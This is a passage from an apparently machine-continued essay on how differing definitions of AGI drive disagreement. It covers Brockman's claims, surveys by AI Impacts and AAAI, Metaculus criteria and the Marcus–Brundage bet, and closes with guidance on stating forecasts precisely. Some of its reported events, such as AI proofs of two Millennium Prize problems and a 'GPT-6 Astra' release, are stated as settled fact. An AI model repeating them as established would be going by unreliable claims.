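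Brockman had also been more specific that spring. In a podcast quoted by StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said he expected AGI "within the next couple years". Its abilities would still be uneven, he said, but it would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Astra failed more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, and OpenAI reported a score of only 41.4% on AutomationBench. These results cast doubt on whether Astra met his spring standard, but they don't prove that it fell short, because benchmark designers tend to pick hard tasks. Brockman could have argued that Astra met the standard or said that he no longer held it, but he did neither and left the decision to each user.

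### A vague destination or a contested idea

Disagreement about AGI may be growing for a more innocent reason. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to the Bay Area at the end of a long drive. From far away, the name is clear enough to steer by, even though nobody has drawn an exact border. As the passengers get close, they start to argue about whether they have arrived.

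On this view, people who never needed a precise definition of AGI now do, and they are filling in details they had left open in good faith. Someone who said "human-level AI" in 2015 had no reason to specify whether the system must remember events from the previous week. Adding that requirement in 2026 could look like moving the goalposts, even though no one had needed to settle the question before.

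The comparison also suggests that the argument will end, because a few miles further on the car will be in the middle of San Francisco and everyone will agree that it has arrived. That is plausible if the definitions are close together. It is less plausible if one person uses "AGI" to mean a system that passes most written tests and another uses it to mean one that can also nurse patients and repair roofs, since those systems may be built many years apart.

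Aguilera Briones has a less hopeful explanation. He draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that some concepts, such as art and politics, are essentially contested. People keep disputing what counts as art because calling something art also praises it, and more facts about the object won't settle how much praise it deserves. "Intelligence" is partly a term of praise too. Aguilera Briones doesn't claim that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, but even a partial fit would help explain why new capability results haven't ended the dispute.

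A verdict that AGI has arrived can also affect share prices, regulation and public spending, so people have reasons to want a particular answer. The term is probably both vague in Irving's sense and contested in Gallie's. Even contested concepts have clear cases. Few people deny that Rembrandt made art, and a machine that could learn and do everything a person can would clearly be AGI under nearly every human-level definition. But the range of capabilities over which people disagree could still be very wide, and current systems fall within it.

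### Giving up the term

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that talk of AGI leads researchers into six traps, including the illusion that they agree on what they are aiming for. They say each trap makes hype harder to tell from reality, and they quote a United Nations advisory body's warning that such confusion can benefit large AI companies at the expense of policymakers and the public. The position paper recommends replacing AGI with more specific goals and making room for several worthwhile goals at once.

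The proposal would improve a lot of research, because a team will know whether it has built a system that can remember a patient's history for a year but may not know whether it has built AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI have already done something similar in business by replacing a contract clause that depended on AGI with fixed dates.

If researchers dropped the term "AGI", people would still want to know whether more compute and better algorithms will produce machines that can do most jobs or learn as quickly as a child. They would also want a short name for such machines, and that name could become as vague as the old one. It may be enough for researchers to keep "AGI" for casual use and name the specific property whenever a conclusion depends on it.

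This is close to what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, which Aguilera Briones also recommends. It means replacing a loose everyday concept with a more exact one designed for a purpose. Carnap's example was "fish", a word that covered whales until zoologists found a narrower category more useful. People don't regard that change as moving the goalposts, partly because zoologists said openly what they had changed and why.

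### What fixing the criteria in advance can do

The Marcus–Brundage bet shows the main benefit of writing criteria down early, which is that neither man can quietly change what counts as eight successes, whatever he says about Astra. A written standard also means either side can be publicly proved wrong. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and anyone could have disproved this by producing a system that solved five.

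But the bettors couldn't settle many of the terms in advance. They later specified that the biographies must match the length and quality of New York Times obituaries. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they narrowed the task about proofs to papers that rely only on results already in formal libraries, or within a few pages of them. A system now has to convert 20 out of 20 such papers. The revision was legitimate because the original wording could have required a system to formalise decades of background mathematics before it reached the proof itself. It also made the task easier, which was against Marcus's interest in the bet. A panel of judges still has broad discretion over what counts as success and how general the winning systems are.

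Criteria set in advance can also be bad. Forrester published its own in August 2025, 13 months before it declared that Astra was AGI, so it could not have fitted them to that result. It defines AGI as software that acts autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Yet "competent AGI", the first of its four stages, only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision, so a system can reach that stage without the autonomy or breadth that the definition requires. Forrester also concedes that Astra loses what it learns at the end of each run, but counts this learning as just enough.

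A fixed test also stops being a good measure once developers start training for it, as happened with the grid puzzles. A company that wanted its announcement taken seriously would therefore have to commit to more than a test. Before training the model, it could publish the property it means by AGI, the kinds of task that count, the pass mark and the conditions under which testers may replace a task. It could then let outsiders choose the tasks and judge the results. Critics could still reject the property, but they would have to do so before they knew whether the model had it.

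## How forecasts of AGI move with the definition

Every forecast of a date for AGI relies on a criterion, stated or not. An October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts gives the clearest measure of how much the criterion matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports its results from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues.

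### Every task or every occupation

Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each one better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to ignore the advantages of simply being human, such as being accepted on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

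The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The averages reached 50% in these years:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to questions about either tasks or occupations, so the 1,714 people who answered about tasks should have held much the same beliefs, on average, as the 774 who answered about occupations. Only 15% of the researchers it contacted took part, and they may not be typical of the field, but the low response rate can't explain a difference between two randomly assigned groups of respondents.

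An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later.

One possible explanation is that people read the questions differently. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, suggest that "occupations" may have made people think of physical work, or of employers adopting the machines despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Physical work is unlikely to be the full explanation, because when respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77.

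The questions also differed in context. Only the one about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the one about occupations, people had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably take "all occupations" more literally than others take "every task". That would be a framing effect, in which two descriptions of the same event bring different things to mind.

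The survey's forecasts also depended on how the question was asked, even when the definition stayed the same. Half the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and the other half gave the probability that it would be reached by certain years. For the question about tasks, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away, while the second group's answers implied 34 years.

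Grace and colleagues don't know how much of the 69-year gap comes from how the questions were framed and how much from what they mean. Researchers could test this by giving both groups the same introduction and examples, and changing only "task" to "occupation" for one group.

Even specialists mix up the wordings. In a chapter of their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues say the task question is about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That phrase comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. A system could satisfy it long before it did *every* task better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues also write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, although AI Impacts had told respondents to leave that out.

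### What has changed since 2023

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called this the most recent large-scale expert survey, but some of its forecasts already look wrong. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Within three years, AI systems had produced proofs for two of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. The survey's dates of 2047 and 2116 are now better evidence of how wording affects forecasts than of when the predicted events will happen.

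In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of a newer survey, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%, which is a real disagreement about a fairly specific event.

The panel's broader forecast had a different target from the one in 2023. It was about AI's effects on society, and the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used yet another target, machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. If a chart joined all these surveys with one line, changes in the line would partly reflect changes in the question.

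### Two lists of criteria on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of its users, avoids some of this ambiguity by publishing exact criteria. It has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another about the first "general" one:

| | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard | A typical college-educated person can easily do everything on the list | At least some people can do everything on the list |
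| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large multiple-choice exam called MMLU |
| Technical skill | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems right at the first attempt |
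| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, using a robot |

Both questions require a single system to meet the whole list, so a developer can't combine a chatbot with a separate game-playing program.

The questions about pronouns and school mathematics in the definition of weakly general AI are no longer much of an obstacle in themselves. GPT-5 already received full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment. But the definition also requires that the system has seen no more than nine SAT exams in training, which is hard to verify for a model trained on much of the internet.

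*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the conversation was the hardest item because it is the only one where somebody actively tries to make the system fail. That argument was good in 2023, but two years later, according to IEEE Spectrum, people who talked for five minutes with both GPT-4.5 and a person picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Expert judges with more time would be harder to fool, but the gap had clearly narrowed.

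*Montezuma's Revenge* is therefore the most likely cause of delay. In the betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on no because of the game and the single-system rule. When that market opened, the Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025. Lower pretraining loss is weak evidence about whether a model can learn this game in 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are much more relevant, although those games are turn-based and this one needs well-timed jumps. A company also has little to gain from showing that its best model can play a game from 1984, so the criterion may delay the question's resolution for reasons unrelated to ability.

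A developer could also satisfy the single-system rule without much breadth, by training one model on exactly these four tasks.

Assembling the model car is the obvious bottleneck for general AI. Scaling has helped a great deal with the exam, where GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020 and several models had passed 86% by 2024. The programming problems are much shorter than the tasks in METR's time-horizon tests. But none of this shows that a robot can fit small parts together. Evidence about robots trained with more data and compute would show this, as would a demonstration with a similar kit.

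Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. This is almost certainly the forecast for the stricter list. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave at least even odds that machines would be able to assemble LEGO from instructions within ten years, or by 2033. The dates may match by coincidence, but the match would make sense if the robotics requirement determines the Metaculus date. In that case, someone who doesn't think AGI requires robotics should expect it earlier than the Metaculus forecast, even if they agree with the forecasters about how fast AI will progress.

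A developer can also settle the question about general AI by credibly stating that its system meets all the criteria. Brockman's announcement in September wouldn't count, because he named no criteria.

### What 76% of AI researchers doubted

The most quoted survey result about scaling comes from a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society. 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

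The full survey had 475 respondents. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about 20% were students, and 53% were in North America (AAAI, 2025). Respondents chose which themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems. If the share for AGI was in that range, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in the topic to choose it.

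The survey question, as published, neither defines AGI nor gives a date. According to The Decoder, the report notes that AGI has no formal definition or agreed test. The journalist Landymore supplies a definition in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, describing AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human cognition, but a respondent could equally have been thinking of a robot that can do any job.

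"Scaling up current AI approaches" is just as open, and the press reports show how differently people can read it:

- Fortune (2025) presents the result as support for LeCun's view that "just scaling up LLMs" won't lead to human-level AI. That is close to the pretraining claim.
- TechSpot describes the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models, which could also include RL and thinking at test time, as in the all-compute claim.
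- The claim that compute plus ordinary algorithmic improvement is enough fits the wording least well, because it expects approaches to change. A respondent who believed it could still have answered "very unlikely".

The date makes the phrase "current approaches" harder to interpret. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and OpenAI released its first reasoning models during that time. Depending on when people answered and how closely they followed the news, they may or may not have counted large-scale RL on reasoning as a current approach.

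Some respondents evidently thought a much bigger change was needed. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that symbolic techniques, such as formal logic, would have to make up at least half of what a system needs for human-level reasoning. This is good evidence that many AAAI members wanted more than better language models.

"Unlikely" can also cover a wide range of beliefs. The AI Impacts survey defined it as a probability of 10% to 40% in one of its questions. A respondent who gave scaling a one-in-three chance and another who gave it one in a thousand could both be among the 76%.

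The result is fairly good evidence that researchers who chose to answer in early 2025 doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI. It is weak evidence against the compute-plus-algorithms claim, and it predates nearly all the results now relevant to that claim.

### Each forecasting method has its own target

Sarma and colleagues compare the main ways of forecasting AGI. Laid side by side, the methods turn out to date different events:

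| Method | Event it dates | Date | What has to be true for the event to be AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's compute model | Developers can afford as much computation as estimates based on the human brain suggest is necessary | About 2050 in the 2020 version, about 2030 with updated trends | That much computation produces human-level ability |
| Extrapolating time horizons | AI agents complete week-long software projects half the time | Late 2026 to the late 2020s | Software projects are a good guide to other work |
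| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every task, or every occupation | 2047, or 2116 | Respondents understood the wording as the reader does |
| Metaculus | One system meets a published list of criteria | About 2033 | The list captures general ability |

The last column lists the linking premise for each method. Sarma and colleagues point out that Cotra's kind of model assumes its premise without demonstrating it. Estimates of the brain's computation also vary by orders of magnitude, so the model's forecast can be off by decades even if the premise is true.

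Another compute-based model, from Tom Davidson, forecasts a different milestone, the point at which AI replaces AI researchers altogether. It estimates that this could come only a few years after AI starts to speed up their research slightly. A system could reach that point before it could do most other jobs.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the signal is stronger because forecast dates have moved earlier under every method. This is true to some extent, since one badly worded question could hardly explain the same shift across all of them. But the methods are less independent than they look, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and the builders of compute models all saw the same new systems and read much of the same research. The shared shift toward earlier dates also doesn't help someone choose between a forecast of 2033 and one of 2116.

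Differences in definition explain only some of the disagreement among AGI forecasts. People in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, still reach very different conclusions when they use the same definition. Agreeing on a definition exposes these disagreements but does not resolve them.

### Same beliefs, different dates

Suppose an AI researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Sarma and colleagues note that both may be correct, because the researcher is predicting when a capability will exist and the economist when it will change the economy.

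The same thing can happen when both people are talking only about capability. Imagine that Ana and Ben have compared notes for months and now agree on everything about future AI systems. The table gives their shared, invented forecasts for the year by which each event has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened:

| One system can… | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| match the median skilled adult on 95% of tests with short, checkable answers | 2027 | 2028 | 2031 |
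| do most jobs that people do entirely at a computer | 2028 | 2032 | 2045 |
| do most jobs, including physical ones | 2032 | 2041 | 2070 |

Suppose a journalist asks two forecasters, Ana and Ben, when AGI will arrive. Ana defines AGI by breadth on tests and says 2028. Ben defines it by paid work of every kind and says 2041. They would accept exactly the same bets about what AI will be able to do and when, but the article describes Ana as an optimist and Ben as a sceptic. If Ben instead gives the year by which he is 90% sure AGI will have arrived, he says 2070, and the apparent disagreement grows from 13 years to 42.

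Ana and Ben can even disagree about scaling. Suppose both expect researchers to invent a fundamentally new learning method in about 2030, and both think no system will do most jobs without it. Ana says scaling is enough for AGI because she expects AI to reach her milestone before the new method arrives, but Ben says it isn't. No experiment could show which of them is right, because they expect the same result from every one.

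Forecasters can also appear to agree when they don't, which is easier to miss. Carla and Ben both say 2041, but Carla means the year systems will pass the tests in the top row, which Ben expects in 2028. A survey that asked only for a year would record them as agreeing.

### How to state a forecast

To prevent this, a forecaster needs to name the property, the test, the threshold and the kind of scaling, as well as a date and a probability. Here is an example with invented numbers:

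- Property: the ability to do freelance work that people deliver entirely by computer.
- Test: 200 new private projects of the kind in the Remote Labor Index, which outsiders choose after the developer has finished training the system.
- Threshold: reasonable clients accept the work on at least 80% of the projects, and the system costs less than the freelancers did.
- Date and probability: 60% by the end of 2030.
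- Kind of scaling: if a system passes, there is a 5% chance that larger pretraining runs alone were enough, a 30% chance that the methods of December 2026 were enough with more compute of every kind, and a 90% chance that compute plus ordinary algorithmic improvement was enough.

The three percentages in the last item overlap, because anything larger pretraining runs can achieve alone is also achievable under the other two claims. Multiplying each percentage by the 60% chance that a system passes by 2030 gives the chance that a system passes by then and the claim holds: 3% for the pretraining claim, 18% for the all-compute claim and 54% for the compute-plus-algorithms claim. Reporting only a "60% chance of AGI by 2030" would leave out the difference between 3% and 54%, which is most of what people argue about in debates over scaling.

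The kind of scaling is the hardest part of the forecast to check. The forecaster could ask a panel to judge it from the developer's scaling curves. The forecaster should also say in advance which changes would count as ordinary, including whether a method for continual learning would count.

Stating any condition that the date depends on also helps. For example, Chollet's estimate that ARC-AGI-3 would last about a year depended on how much companies targeted it. Choosing the projects after training, as in the earlier example, removes some of the uncertainty about targeting.

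A forecast this exact doesn't cover nursing or how quickly a system learns, and *Montezuma's Revenge* shows that an exact criterion can measure something few people care about. Forecasters can reduce that risk by giving dates for several properties, as Ana and Ben could have done by showing the journalist their table.
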